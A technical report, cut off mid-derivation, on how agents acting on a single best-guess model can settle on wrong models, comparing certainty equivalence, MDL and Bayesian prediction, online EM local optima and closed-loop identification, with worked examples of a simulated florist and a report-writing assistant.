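# Whether AI agents that act on a single best-guess model become locked into wrong models

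## What does it mean for an agent to be locked into a wrong model?

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn how the environment responds while already making decisions. A shop learns about demand from sales at the prices it sets, and a controller learns how a machine behaves from its response to commands. The agent can work with a single best-guess model and revise it as data come in, or it can keep probabilities over many candidate models. Either way, its choices affect what data it sees. Researchers in economics and adaptive control (the engineering of controllers for systems whose behaviour is partly unknown) have known since the 1970s that learning can stop too early for this reason. Economists call this incomplete learning, and control engineers call it the closed-loop identification problem. This report uses lock-in for both, meaning that the agent has settled on a wrong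 model and the data it goes on to collect never correct it.

In *Learning to bid and bundle*, Mohammadi (2026) gives an example of lock-in using a simulated online florist that can buy clicks from a search engine but does not know how strongly clicks respond to its bid. Some visitors arrive without advertising, so a florist that stops bidding still sells bouquets but learns nothing more about paid clicks. In one test, affordable bids would have attracted more clicks, but the florist initially gave this possibility a probability of only 2%. A florist that planned each season around its average estimate never placed a bid, and each season it earned less than half the revenue of a fully informed seller. The simulation used no retailer's records, so it shows that lock-in can happen but not how often it happens to real sellers.

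A smaller example is enough for the definitions. An assistant writes reports for one user and can make each report brief or detailed. Afterwards it observes only whether the user is satisfied, and each reaction depends only on the format of that report. The assistant considers two hypotheses about the user:

| Probability that the user is satisfied | Brief report | Detailed report |
|---|---|---|
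| Under H1 (true) | 60% | 90% |
| Under H2 | 60% | 30% |

The assistant does not know that H1 is true. If it did, it would write detailed reports, but brief ones would be better under H2. Economists have long used similar examples. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) describes one by McLennan, in which a seller knows that one of two demand models is correct but can still fail to find out which.

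### Hypotheses and estimates

A hypothesis, in this setting, gives the probability of every outcome for every action. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it assigns to the outcomes that the agent actually saw, given the actions that it took:

$$L_t(H) = \prod_{s=1}^{t} P(y_s \mid a_s, H).$$

A satisfied reaction to a detailed report multiplies the likelihood of H1 by 0.9 and that of H2 by 0.3. The likelihoods are conditional on the actions $a_s$ and leave out the probability of choosing them. The agent chose them based on earlier data, so that probability is the same under every hypothesis.

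Before any data arrive, the agent may give each hypothesis a weight $w(H)$, the prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood into the posterior, the probabilities of all the hypotheses after the data:

$$P(H \mid \text{data}) = \frac{w(H)\,L_t(H)}{\sum_{H'} w(H')\,L_t(H')}.$$

A point estimate is a single model that the agent treats as true. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the hypothesis with the largest $L_t(H)$, and the maximum-a-posteriori (MAP) estimate is the one with the largest $w(H)\,L_t(H)$. The two agree when the prior is uniform (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*). Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, note that fitting a neural network with a suitable penalty against overfitting, and then predicting with that one network, amounts to an approximate search for a MAP estimate. A full Bayesian predictor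 instead averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

### From an estimate to an action

None of this yet determines what the agent does. The simplest rule is certainty equivalence: choose whatever would be best if the point estimate were exactly right. In the notation of *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025), slightly simplified, the policy is

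$$\pi^*(\hat\phi) \in \arg\min_{\pi} J(\pi, \hat\phi),$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the estimate and $J$ is the cost that the policy $\pi$ would incur in a world that matched it. The policy depends on the estimate and on nothing else. An agent with ten observations and an agent with ten million act alike if their estimates coincide. Hardt and Recht regard this as standard engineering practice and as near-optimal in a surprising number of problems, partly because feedback often compensates for errors in the model.

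An agent is greedy if it always takes the action that looks best now and never acts in order to learn. Exploration means taking an action partly for the information it brings, and it can increase losses. In a strong market where the florist's ordinary plans already included bids, Mohammadi found that the greedy version lost about 11 dollars over 500 seasons, while a version that explored lost 25.

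The literature uses "certainty equivalence" rather loosely. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) defines it as fitting a model and then designing the controller as if that model were true, but its favourable result for learning during operation is for an algorithm that also perturbs its actions at random. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) describes a family of such methods, which shrink the perturbation towards zero at a carefully chosen rate because exploring at a constant rate would hurt performance too much in the long run. A theorem that certainty equivalence performs well and an example in which it gets stuck may therefore concern different agents. Below, "certainty equivalence" on its own means the rule without added exploration.

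Regret measures the damage. If $\mu^*$ is the expected reward of the best action and $\mu(a_t)$ that of the action taken at step $t$, then

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^* - \mu(a_t)\big).$$

If regret grows sublinearly, for instance like $\log T$ or $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step goes to zero, which it never does if regret grows linearly. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, say an algorithm succeeds if its regret is sublinear and fails if it is linear. They stress that even a very small probability of getting stuck forever makes expected regret linear.

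Linear regret and lock-in often go together, but neither implies the other. An agent that keeps trying random actions at a constant rate has linear regret even if it learned the true model long ago. An agent can also hold a wrong model for ever without adding to its regret. Of the 25 candidate markets that the simulated florist considers, ten have shoppers who would always pay at least the list price for a bouquet. These ten predict identical purchases and have the same best discount. A florist in one of them never finds out which it is in, but mistaking it for another of the ten doesn't reduce the florist's earnings.

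### Four ways of being wrong

An agent with a wrong model may only need more time. This is slow correction, in which the agent will eventually receive the data that correct its model. Poland and Hutter studied a predictor that uses the MAP estimate on a sequence it cannot influence. If the true distribution is among countably many hypotheses, the total squared error of its predictions over an infinite future is finite. The bound is exponentially worse than the one for the Bayesian average, which is a serious difference in practice, but the predictor does recover.

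Under permanent lock-in, waiting does not help. The agent's policy produces data that agree with its model, and the evidence against the model lies behind actions that the policy never takes. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, restate a result of Borkar and Varaiya from 1979 for an agent that repeatedly fits the most likely model and follows the policy that is optimal for it. In the limit, such an agent can be sure only of predicting correctly along its own path:

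$$p_\infty(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) = p^*(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)).$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the next one, $p_\infty$ and $\pi_\infty$ are the limiting model and policy, and $p^*$ is the truth. The equation covers only the action $\pi_\infty(s)$. Slivkins and colleagues call a wrong model a decoy if its recommended action is suboptimal and yields exactly the results that the model predicts.

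An agent that corrects a wrong model slowly can behave for a long time just like one that is locked in. Mohammadi gave the same pessimistic prior to a florist that uses Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. With one draw per season and a 2% chance that the draw favours bidding, the first bid comes after $1/0.02 = 50$ seasons on average. The probability that this florist has still not bid after ten seasons is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, and in that case its record matches that of the florist that never bids. With a fresh draw in each of the 20 periods of a season, the average wait falls to $1/(1 - 0.98^{20})$, or about three seasons. A finite record without bids therefore doesn't show whether an agent is locked in. That depends on whether the agent's rule could ever produce the missing data.

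An agent is stuck in a bad local optimum when its data already favour a better model but its fitting procedure has failed to find it. The standard example is expectation-maximisation (EM), which fits models with hidden variables by alternating between inferring those variables under the current estimate and adjusting the estimate to fit. In *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied data drawn from three or more bell-shaped groups, with no record of which group each point came from. They showed that even with infinite data and well-separated groups of equal size, the likelihood can have local peaks that are arbitrarily worse than the highest one. From a random start, the probability that EM ends at a bad point approaches one exponentially fast as the number of groups grows. A better starting point might fix this, but more data or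 bolder actions would not.

Finally, the truth may be missing from the list. Realizability is the assumption that the true model is among the agent's hypotheses, and misspecification is its failure. The two-hypothesis assistant satisfies realizability by construction, since H1 is true. When it fails, one can still ask which hypothesis comes closest, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

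$$D(\pi \,\|\, f) = \int \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{f(y)}\,dy,$$

where $\pi$ now stands for the true distribution of the data and $f$ for a model. It is the average log-likelihood advantage of the truth over the model, on data drawn from the truth, and it is zero only if the two match. Mohammadi's florist runs into misspecification when some shoppers hold out for a better discount. Its hypotheses contain no such shoppers, so it records each wait as a lost sale. Once waiting is frequent, its posterior drifts towards markets weaker than the real one. Poland and Hutter note that both Bayesian and MAP prediction need the truth in the class in general, although a hypothesis close enough to the truth can still predict well.

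### What the agent keeps of its data

Two agents may both act on a single estimate and differ in what stands behind it. The greedy algorithm of Slivkins and colleagues refits at every round, and picks the reward function $f$ that minimises the squared error over the whole history of contexts $x_s$, actions $a_s$ and rewards $r_s$:

$$f_t = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{s \le t} \big(f(x_s, a_s) - r_s\big)^2.$$

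World-model agents such as DreamerV3 learn a simulator of their environment and train their policy inside it. They also fit the simulator to a stored buffer of past experience, as Mete and colleagues describe. An agent that refits on its full history has a single best-guess model at any moment, but it keeps all the evidence for the alternatives. If new data begin to favour another model, the agent evaluates that model on all the old observations as well.

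Online EM dispenses with the archive. Cappé (2010), in *Online Expectation-Maximisation*, uses "online" to mean that the algorithm updates its estimate with each observation and does not store the data. Suppose that the user's reactions also depend on whether the user is in a hurry, which the assistant cannot see. After each reaction $Y_n$ the assistant infers the hidden state $X_n$ under its current estimate $\theta_{n-1}$, blends the result into a running average $S_n$, computes a new estimate from that average, and throws the reaction away:

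$$S_n = (1-\gamma_n)\,S_{n-1} + \gamma_n\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{n-1}}\big[s(X_n, Y_n) \mid Y_n\big], \qquad \theta_n = \bar\theta(S_n).$$

The function $s$ extracts the relevant statistics, $\bar\theta$ turns them into the best-fitting parameters, and the step size $\gamma_n$ shrinks over time. An inference that the assistant made under a poor early estimate is now part of the average, as if it had been an observation. Ordinary EM would reinterpret the old reaction using the new estimate, but the online version cannot because the reaction is no longer available.

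It is unclear how much early mistakes matter in the long run. Each update also reduces the weight of everything before it, so early mistakes fade. Cappé reports that in a realizable problem, the runs that reach the true parameter are eventually as accurate as maximum likelihood on the full data, given some extra averaging. But a run may settle elsewhere, and the starting value has the most influence on where it settles. *Online EM Algorithm for Latent Data Models* (Cappé and Moulines, 2007) proves convergence only to stationary points of the KL divergence, where its gradient vanishes, and these include bad local optima.

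Discarding data is also harmless when the agent keeps a good enough summary. Without the hidden hurry, four counts (satisfied and dissatisfied reactions to each format) are enough to compute the likelihood of both hypotheses exactly. An exact posterior is also an adequate summary. The florist multiplies its stored probabilities by the likelihood of each new observation, and can then discard the observation without losing any information that bears on the choice among its hypotheses. An agent does lose information when it keeps a running estimate but has neither the data nor an adequate summary of them.

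### Representation and choice

How an agent represents its uncertainty and how it chooses its actions are separate design decisions, which gives four combinations:

| | Greedy choice | Exploring choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Point estimate** | Certainty equivalence on the best-fitting model | Certainty equivalence with random perturbations; fitting with a bonus for models that promise high reward |
| **Posterior** | Myopic Bayesian agent, which maximises the expected reward of the current step | Thompson sampling; greedy choice on the posterior average with random actions mixed in |

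The florist that never bids belongs in the lower left cell, although Mohammadi labels it certainty equivalence. It keeps an exact posterior over its hypotheses and plans for the posterior average. It looks ahead to the end of the season, so it is not strictly myopic, but it never bids in order to learn. Results in the right-hand column are mixed. Averaged over markets, a florist that added random bids and discounts to its plan lost 888 dollars over 500 seasons, while one that sampled a hypothesis from its posterior in every period lost 34 dollars.

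The table also helps in interpreting experiments. In *Learning to Price with Reference Effects* (2017), where no price could exceed 1, a seller that sampled from its posterior did better than one that acted on the maximum-likelihood estimate, by 0.5 per episode after 1,000 episodes. Random price changes did not help the second seller. The sellers differ both in what they keep (a posterior or a single estimate) and in how they choose prices, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Mohammadi's no-bidding test isolates the effect of how an agent chooses, because its florists start from the same prior, update the same exact posterior, and differ only in how they use it to choose a bid. One florist bids after three seasons on average, and the other never does.

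## Does a single best guess go wrong when data arrive whatever the agent does?

The florist that never bids would have learned how paid clicks respond if someone else had set its bids. Many learners get data that don't depend on their own choices. A weather forecaster finds out whether it rains tomorrow whatever she predicts today, and the report-writing assistant would see the same reactions whatever it believed if the user's employer fixed the format of every report. When an agent has no influence on its data, problems can come only from how it represents and updates its beliefs. Using a single best guess then mostly slows learning. The agent may hold wrong models for much longer than a Bayesian would, but the data eventually correct its predictions. An agent does worse if its fitting procedure never finds the best guess.

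### Predicting with one model

The agent that Poland and Hutter study sees a sequence of symbols one at a time and predicts each symbol before it arrives. It can use the full Bayesian average over its hypotheses, which they call the Bayes mixture, or a single hypothesis chosen by two-part minimum description length (MDL). MDL picks the hypothesis with the smallest value of

$$-\log_2 w(H) - \log_2 L_t(H).$$

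Here $-\log_2 w(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and $-\log_2 L_t(H)$ is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. Minimising their sum is the same as maximising $w(H)\,L_t(H)$, so the MDL choice is the MAP estimate.

There are two ways to turn this choice into a prediction. Static MDL finds the best hypothesis for the past and uses whatever that hypothesis predicts. Dynamic MDL appends each possible next symbol $a$ to the past $x$, looks for the best hypothesis for each extended sequence, and compares the scores:

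$$\varrho(a \mid x) = \frac{\max_H w(H)\,H(xa)}{\max_H w(H)\,H(x)},$$

where $H(x)$ is the probability that $H$ gives to the sequence $x$. Different symbols may get their scores from different hypotheses, so the results can add up to more than one and usually need rescaling. Dynamic MDL takes almost as much computation as the full mixture, and practitioners mostly use the static version.

Suppose a coin is either fair or always lands tails, with equal prior weights, and the first toss is tails. The always-tails hypothesis now has the higher score, so static MDL gives heads a probability of zero on the next toss, while rescaled dynamic MDL gives it 20% and the Bayes mixture about 17%. If the coin is fair, static MDL has ruled out an event that happens half the time. The KL divergence between the truth and its prediction is then infinite, which is why Poland and Hutter prefer to measure squared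 error. The mistake lasts only until the first head, which eliminates the always-tails hypothesis.

### The price in total error

For the Bayes mixture there is a classical bound, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1978. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution, $w$ its prior weight and $\xi$ the mixture. If $\mu$ is among the hypotheses, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E} \sum_a \big(\mu(a \mid x_{<t}) - \xi(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

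The left side is the total expected squared error of the predictions over an infinite future. The truth is one of the terms in the mixture, so the mixture gives any sequence at least $w$ times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's probability therefore never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$, however long the sequence. On average, this logarithm equals the sum of the KL divergences at each step, and the squared error at each step is no larger than the KL divergence there.

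The argument does not apply to MDL, because MDL keeps changing its hypothesis. In the dynamic version, the scores of the possible next symbols can add up to more than the score of the past. Rescaling removes the excess, and Poland and Hutter prove that the total expected error it adds is at most $1/w$. All their bounds for MDL are of order $1/w$.

A prior weight of $2^{-20}$ belongs to a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe, or to one among about a million equally likely hypotheses. The bound for the mixture is then about 14, while $1/w$ is about a million. With the constants included, the bounds are:

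| Predictor | Bound on total squared error | Value for $w = 2^{-20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes mixture | $\ln(1/w)$ | about 14 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | $2/w$ | about 2.1 million |
| Static MDL | $21/w$ | about 22 million |

A finite total limits how often the agent can be badly wrong. The expected number of steps at which a predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most the bound on the total divided by $0.1^2$. This limit is about 1,400 steps for the mixture and about 2.2 billion for static MDL. Because both are finite, both predictors converge to the true probabilities with probability one, as long as the truth is in the class.

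Poland and Hutter give an example in which MDL does not do much better than these upper bounds. In terms of the assistant, suppose that the user is satisfied with every report. Besides this true hypothesis, the assistant considers about a million others, under each of which the user is satisfied until a particular report and dissatisfied from that report on. All the hypotheses have nearly the same prior weight, but the prior slightly favours earlier turning points. Static MDL then starts with the hypothesis that the user will dislike the first report. When the user likes it, static MDL moves on to the hypothesis that dissatisfaction starts with the second report, and so on. It predicts dissatisfaction with certainty about a million times in a row and is wrong every time. Dynamic MDL does badly even without the slight tilt in the prior, since it puts the chance of dissatisfaction at 50% each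 time.

The mixture's squared errors add up to only about 1.3, because it spreads its probability over all the turning points that are still possible. The chance of dissatisfaction with the next report is therefore one divided by the number of remaining hypotheses.

### Coin flips

One might suspect that such failures need artificial hypotheses about sudden changes. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, show that total error of order $1/w$ is possible even if every hypothesis is just a coin with a fixed bias. The true coin is fair. There are $2^N - 1$ false ones, and the $k$-th lands heads with probability

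$$\theta_k = \tfrac12 + 2^{-k-1},$$

that is, 75%, 62.5%, 56.25% and so on. All coins have prior weight $2^{-N}$. The total squared error of static MDL is then at least $(2^N - 5)/84$. For $N = 20$ this comes to about 12,500, against a bound of 14 for the mixture.

After $n$ tosses of a fair coin, the observed frequency of heads typically differs from one half by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The $k$-th false coin can therefore be the best fit until around toss $4^k$. While MDL uses it, each prediction has a squared error of $4^{-(k+1)}$. Coins with smaller errors can be used for proportionally longer, so each of the million false coins adds roughly the same amount to the total error. The mixture avoids this because nearly all of the million coins are almost exactly fair, and together they dominate the average even when one visibly biased coin happens to fit best.

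But most of the error lies further in the future than any agent will ever reach. The twentieth coin drops out only after about a trillion tosses, so only about twenty of the million coins contribute much before then. At any given moment the error is small, and Poland and Hutter give an explicit bound on it that shrinks roughly like $1/n$. For $N = 20$ and a million tosses, the expected squared error is at most 0.00011, or about one percentage point in the estimated bias. They call this slow convergence tolerable in practice, unlike the case of the sudden changes, where the error stays large for about $1/w$ steps.

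The result also depends more on the false hypotheses than on the true one. MDL does badly here because so many coins with the same weight have biases close to one half. If coins very close to the truth have longer descriptions, and so smaller weights, MDL's total error is of the same order as $\log_2(1/w)$. For example, with a prior on finite binary fractions that uses at least one bit for every digit, the total in simulations was no more than about half of $\log_2(1/w)$, or 10 for a 20-bit hypothesis. MDL is also safe with a short list of coins, since its total error is then at most of the order of the number of coins plus $\log_2(1/w)$. An agent choosing between five candidate rates therefore risks little by using only the best one.

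### What the bounds cover

Poland and Hutter extend the comparison to decisions. If an agent acts on its predictions and cannot affect the sequence, its average regret under MDL goes to zero for any loss function that is bounded at each step. In *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, Poland and Hutter (2005) have the agent predict an output from an input, and again obtain $\ln(1/w)$ for the mixture and $21/w$ for static MDL, with a different measure of distance. The inputs can come from any mechanism, so they could include the agent's own actions. But the bounds only cover predictions for inputs that occur, and an agent that chooses its inputs may never see the ones that matter.

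These results apply to countable lists of hypotheses. With continuous parameters, the total error of the mixture grows like the logarithm of the number of observations instead of staying finite. MDL can match that growth rate if the parameters are rounded to a grid, under suitable conditions and with a suitable prior. Poland and Hutter warn that a MAP estimate taken directly from a continuous class can be very bad in general.

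An agent can predict accurately without having found the true model. In one of their examples, the truth is an endless run of zeros, with prior weight 1/8. The other hypothesis has the rest of the weight and gives a one at step $t$ the probability $2^{-t}$. Under this hypothesis ones become rare so quickly that even an endless run of zeros is too little evidence against it to make an MDL agent switch to the truth. An agent that uses the full posterior doesn't settle on the truth either, and the probability it gives the truth stays at about one third. Neither agent loses much, because the predictions of the wrong hypothesis soon become indistinguishable from the right ones.

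### Online EM, step by step

In the cases so far, the agent has always found the hypothesis with the highest score. Poland and Hutter (2006) point out in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that, in practice, MDL users usually find only a local maximum. EM can also end at a local maximum, whether or not it runs online.

Cappé and Moulines illustrate their version of online EM with a mixture of Poisson distributions, the usual model for counts. Suppose that the assistant now serves many users and counts the follow-up questions after each report. Users are of two types, which the assistant cannot observe. A share $\omega_1$ of them belongs to type 1 and asks $\lambda_1$ questions on average, while a share $\omega_2$ belongs to type 2 and asks $\lambda_2$. The assistant keeps two running statistics for each type: $s_j$, the share of users that it has attributed to type $j$, and $q_j$,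 the average number of questions attributed to that type, counted over all users. When a user asks $y$ questions, the assistant first works out the probability that the user is of type $j$, given its current estimates:

$$r_j = \frac{\omega_j \lambda_j^{y} e^{-\lambda_j}}{\sum_l \omega_l \lambda_l^{y} e^{-\lambda_l}}.$$

It then moves both statistics a little towards the new observation, with step size $\gamma$,

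$$s_j \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,s_j + \gamma\, r_j, \qquad q_j \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,q_j + \gamma\, r_j\, y,$$

and finally computes new estimates from them:

$$\omega_j = s_j, \qquad \lambda_j = q_j / s_j.$$

Suppose the assistant currently estimates that the two types of user are equally common, and that type 1 asks 2 questions on average and type 2 asks 6. A user then asks 5. The assistant calculates an 18% probability that this user is type 1 and an 82% probability that the user is type 2. With a step size of 0.1, the estimated averages move to 2.12 and 5.85, and the shares to 47% and 53%.

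EM keeps a probability distribution over the hidden variables but not over the parameters. The assistant is unsure which type this user belongs to, so it splits the observation between the types, 18% and 82%. It has only one value for each parameter, and it computes the split as if those values, 2 and 6, were certainly correct. With the same two values, it would compute the same split after ten users as after ten thousand.

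Cappé and Moulines prove that the estimates converge to stationary points, good or bad, under a few conditions. The step sizes must lie between 0 and 1, their sum must be infinite so that the estimate can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite so that the noise dies out. The running statistics must also stay within their permitted region, which is not a trivial condition. Without noise, a small enough step always reduces the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model. The estimates also converge with noise, even if the model is wrong.

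### Two types that never separate

The simplest failure needs no complicated likelihood. Suppose that the true averages are 2 and 6, that both types are equally common, and that the assistant starts by assuming that each type asks 4 questions. The two types then explain any count equally well, so $r_j = \omega_j$ whatever the user does. Putting this into the updates gives

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\lambda_j + \gamma\, y$$

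for both types. The two averages go up and down together and remain equal for ever. In the long run both settle at 4, the average over all users, and the assistant never discovers that there are two types. The counts contain plenty of evidence of this, since they vary twice as much as a single Poisson distribution with mean 4 would allow.

However, any random difference between the starting averages is enough to escape this failure. If they start at 4.01 and 3.99, the higher one gets slightly more credit for the high counts and the lower one for the low counts. In this example, the expected gap between them initially grows by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ with each user. The starting point with equal averages is a saddle, where the likelihood is flat but rises in some directions.

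### False peaks

A local maximum is more serious, because the likelihood falls in every direction around it and a small push doesn't help. The bad maxima that Jin and colleagues found for three or more groups are surprising, because the setting they studied should favour EM. Each group has the same known spread in all directions, so only the centres are unknown. Nathan Srebro had conjectured that no bad local maxima exist under these conditions.

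Their counterexample for three groups puts two fairly close together and the third far away. The bad solution has one centre halfway between the two neighbouring groups and two centres at the distant one. Moving one of those two centres to the neighbouring groups would give a better solution. But EM assigns a centre at the distant group practically no share of the points in the other two groups, so those points have almost no effect on its updated position.

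For $M$ groups, their recipe for a random start draws $M$ data points and uses them as the initial centres. EM then converges to a bad solution with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-cM},$$

where $c > 0$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. They also analysed a variant of EM that takes small gradient steps, and proved that from a random start it almost never ends at a saddle of the kind in the two-type example. So the main obstacle is false peaks.

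A rough calculation shows why the number of groups matters so much. With $M$ groups, the probability that each gets exactly one initial centre under the recipe is $M!/M^M$. This is 22% for three groups, 0.036% for ten and about one in 43 million for twenty. EM can sometimes repair an uneven start, so these are not the probabilities of success, but they fall at the kind of rate the theorem describes.

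EM does much better with two groups. Jin and colleagues plot the likelihood for true centres at −4 and 4 and find only two maxima, both of which are the correct solution with the labels swapped. The only other flat point is a saddle with both centres at zero. In 2016 they had numerical evidence, but no proof, that this holds for two groups in general. They also cite Balakrishnan and colleagues, who showed that for two well-separated groups EM reaches a nearly optimal solution if it starts within a fairly large region around it. A good start can help with more groups too. Dasgupta and Schulman, whom Jin and colleagues also discuss, start with too many centres and later remove the surplus, and they prove that this works if the groups are far enough apart. The negative theorem is therefore about EM with a naive start, and someone who knows roughly where the groups are has much less reason to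 worry.

### Restarts, step sizes and posteriors

An agent can run EM from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. This solves the problem of identical averages, and with three or four groups it often avoids false peaks too. But Jin and colleagues point out that the number of random restarts needed grows exponentially with $M$. With online EM, an agent that has discarded its data cannot restart, so it has to run all its copies in parallel from the beginning and compare how well they predict.

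Step sizes affect how long early mistakes last. With $\gamma_n = 1/n$, the running statistics are plain averages, and after 10,000 observations the first hundred still carry 1% of the weight. With $\gamma_n = n^{-0.6}$, they carry less than one part in $10^{30}$. The estimate is noisier because it relies on fewer observations at a time, so Cappé and Moulines recommend averaging the later estimates. They tested this on 500 simulated data sets from two overlapping regression curves. With 10,000 observations, the $1/n$ version was still clearly biased, while the version with slower steps and averaging was about as accurate as the theory allows. Better step sizes help an agent that is already approaching the right peak, but they don't reliably move it from one peak to another.

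A posterior over the parameters would deal with both failures. Suppose the assistant considers 20 possible averages for each of the two types, which makes 400 pairs, and the true pair is among them. For each pair, it can add up the probabilities of the two types to get the exact probability of every count. It then multiplies the probabilities of the observed counts as usual. This calculation doesn't depend on a starting point, and the assistant doesn't have to go through worse pairs to reach a better one. With equal prior weights, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error is $\ln 400$, or about 6. The posterior gives (2, 6) and (6, 2) equal weight, so its mean for each type is still 4. An assistant that acted on those means would be back where it started, so it has to average the pairs' predictions instead of their parameters.

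An agent with a single best guess could also avoid the false peaks by searching all 400 pairs for the best one, because the trap comes from improving an estimate in small local steps. It would still converge more slowly, as MDL does. In larger problems, both the full search and the full posterior take too much computation. With ten types and 20 possible averages for each, there are about ten trillion combinations. Solomonoff's bound would still be only 30, but no assistant can update ten trillion probabilities after every report, and a particle approximation that keeps a few thousand combinations may have dropped the right one.

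## When does acting on the best guess hide the evidence against it?

Suppose the assistant now decides for itself whether to write brief or detailed reports. It has only the two hypotheses H1 and H2, and H1 is true, so neither a poor search nor a missing hypothesis can lead it to the wrong model. It begins with one detailed report, which the user happens to dislike. This has a 10% probability under H1 and 70% under H2, so H2 fits the data seven times as well, and the assistant acts on it.

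H2 recommends brief reports. Both hypotheses predict that the user will like 60% of them, so every reaction to a brief report multiplies both likelihoods by the same number. After a thousand brief reports, the likelihood of H2 is still exactly seven times that of H1. The user has liked about 600 of them but would have liked about 900 detailed ones. The assistant keeps sending brief reports forever, and gets an average of 0.3 fewer satisfied reactions per report than it would with detailed ones. Using a MAP estimate would help only if the prior probability of H1 were above 7/8.

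The first report fails one time in ten, which adds $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$ per round to the expected regret. The assistant can also get stuck later. If the user likes the first detailed report and dislikes the second, the likelihoods are 0.09 for H1 and 0.21 for H2, and the assistant switches to brief reports for good. The total probability of getting stuck, summed over all such sequences, is about 22%, which gives an expected loss of nearly 0.07 per round. The first two reports account for 19 of the 22 percentage points. After a few more successes, H1 is so far ahead that a single failure no longer makes the assistant switch.

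### Closed-loop identification

In control engineering, a system runs in a closed loop when measurements of its state determine the next command. The early theorems on closed-loop learning are about controlled Markov chains, which move between a finite number of states with probabilities that depend on the current state, the command and an unknown parameter. After each move, the agent computes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the parameter and gives the command it has assigned to that estimate.

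Mandl proved in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth with probability one under an identifiability condition. As Clifton (2013) states it in *Numerical Methods for Parameter Estimation in Stochastic Systems*, for any two parameter values there must be some state in which they predict different moves under every command. The assistant's problem has only one state, so the condition requires any two hypotheses to make different predictions about every action. H1 and H2 violate it because they make the same prediction about brief reports. Mete, Singh and Kumar, in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, call the condition very restrictive, since even multi-armed bandits do not satisfy it. In a bandit problem the agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, and two models can easily make the same prediction about one option and different predictions about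 another.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, studied what can still be proved without Mandl's condition. They assumed a finite list of parameter values that includes the true one. They also assumed that the chain can get from any state to any other, and that each move between two states is either impossible for all parameter values and commands or has at least some fixed minimum probability for all of them. Under these assumptions, the estimate stops changing after a finite time, and the final model satisfies the equation for $p_\infty$ above. That equation guarantees correct predictions only under the agent's own commands, which is called closed-loop identification. The system may not end up behaving as if the agent had known the true parameter value all along. Borkar and Varaiya gave a small example of this failure, which Clifton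 simulates.

The chain in the example has two states. It always returns from state 2 to state 1, and it moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability $0.5 + (2-u)\alpha$, where $u$ is the command and $\alpha$ is the unknown parameter. The agent knows that $\alpha$ is 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03, and the true value is 0.02. It gives the command $u = 1$ if its estimate is 0.02 and $u = 2$ otherwise. It starts in state 1 with $u = 1$, so the probability of moving to state 2 is 51%, 52% or 53% under the three candidates. The candidate with the highest likelihood is then 0.03 if the chain moves and 0.01 if it stays, so the agent switches to $u = 2$ either way. This makes $(2-u)\alpha$ zero, so the probability is 50% under all three candidates and the estimate never changes again.

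This agent ends up wrong every time, because a single observation can never make the middle value the best fit. It settles on 0.03 with probability 52% and on 0.01 with probability 48%. When Clifton kept the command at zero regardless of the estimate, the same estimator settled on the correct value, 0.02. The example fixes the commands in advance and has no rewards, so it shows how an agent can end up with a wrong model but not that the mistake reduces reward.

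If the parameter can take a continuum of values, the estimate may never settle. Clifton reports a counterexample by Kumar in which it keeps moving forever with probability one. Sagalovsky later showed that if the probabilities depend linearly on a single parameter and the commands change smoothly enough with the estimate, the estimate converges and the limiting model again matches the truth under the agent's own commands.

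Linear control systems have the same limitation, and here simple algebra is enough to see it. Suppose the state follows $x_{t+1} = A_0 x_t + B_0 u_t$ plus noise, and the controller uses the feedback rule $u_t = L x_t$. Substituting the rule gives

$$x_{t+1} = (A_0 + B_0 L)\,x_t + \text{noise}.$$

*On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) notes that, by observing the states, the controller can at best estimate the sum $A_0 + B_0 L$ accurately. With $A_0 = 1.2$, $B_0 = 1$ and $L = -0.7$, the sum is 0.5. A machine with $A = 0.85$ and $B = 0.5$ would behave identically under this rule. If left alone, the first machine amplifies disturbances, while the second damps them. The second also responds half as strongly to commands. The controller has to depart from the rule to tell the two machines apart.

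### Why the lasting mistakes are pessimistic

The assistant underestimates what it could achieve, and so did the florist that never bid. This is no accident. Let $J(\phi, \theta)$ be the long-run average reward of policy $\phi$ in a world with parameter $\theta$, and let $J^*(\theta)$ be the highest average reward possible in that world. If an agent settles on the estimate $\hat\theta$ and follows the policy $\hat\phi$ that is optimal for it, then

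$$J^*(\hat\theta) = J(\hat\phi, \hat\theta) = J(\hat\phi, \theta_0) \le J^*(\theta_0),$$

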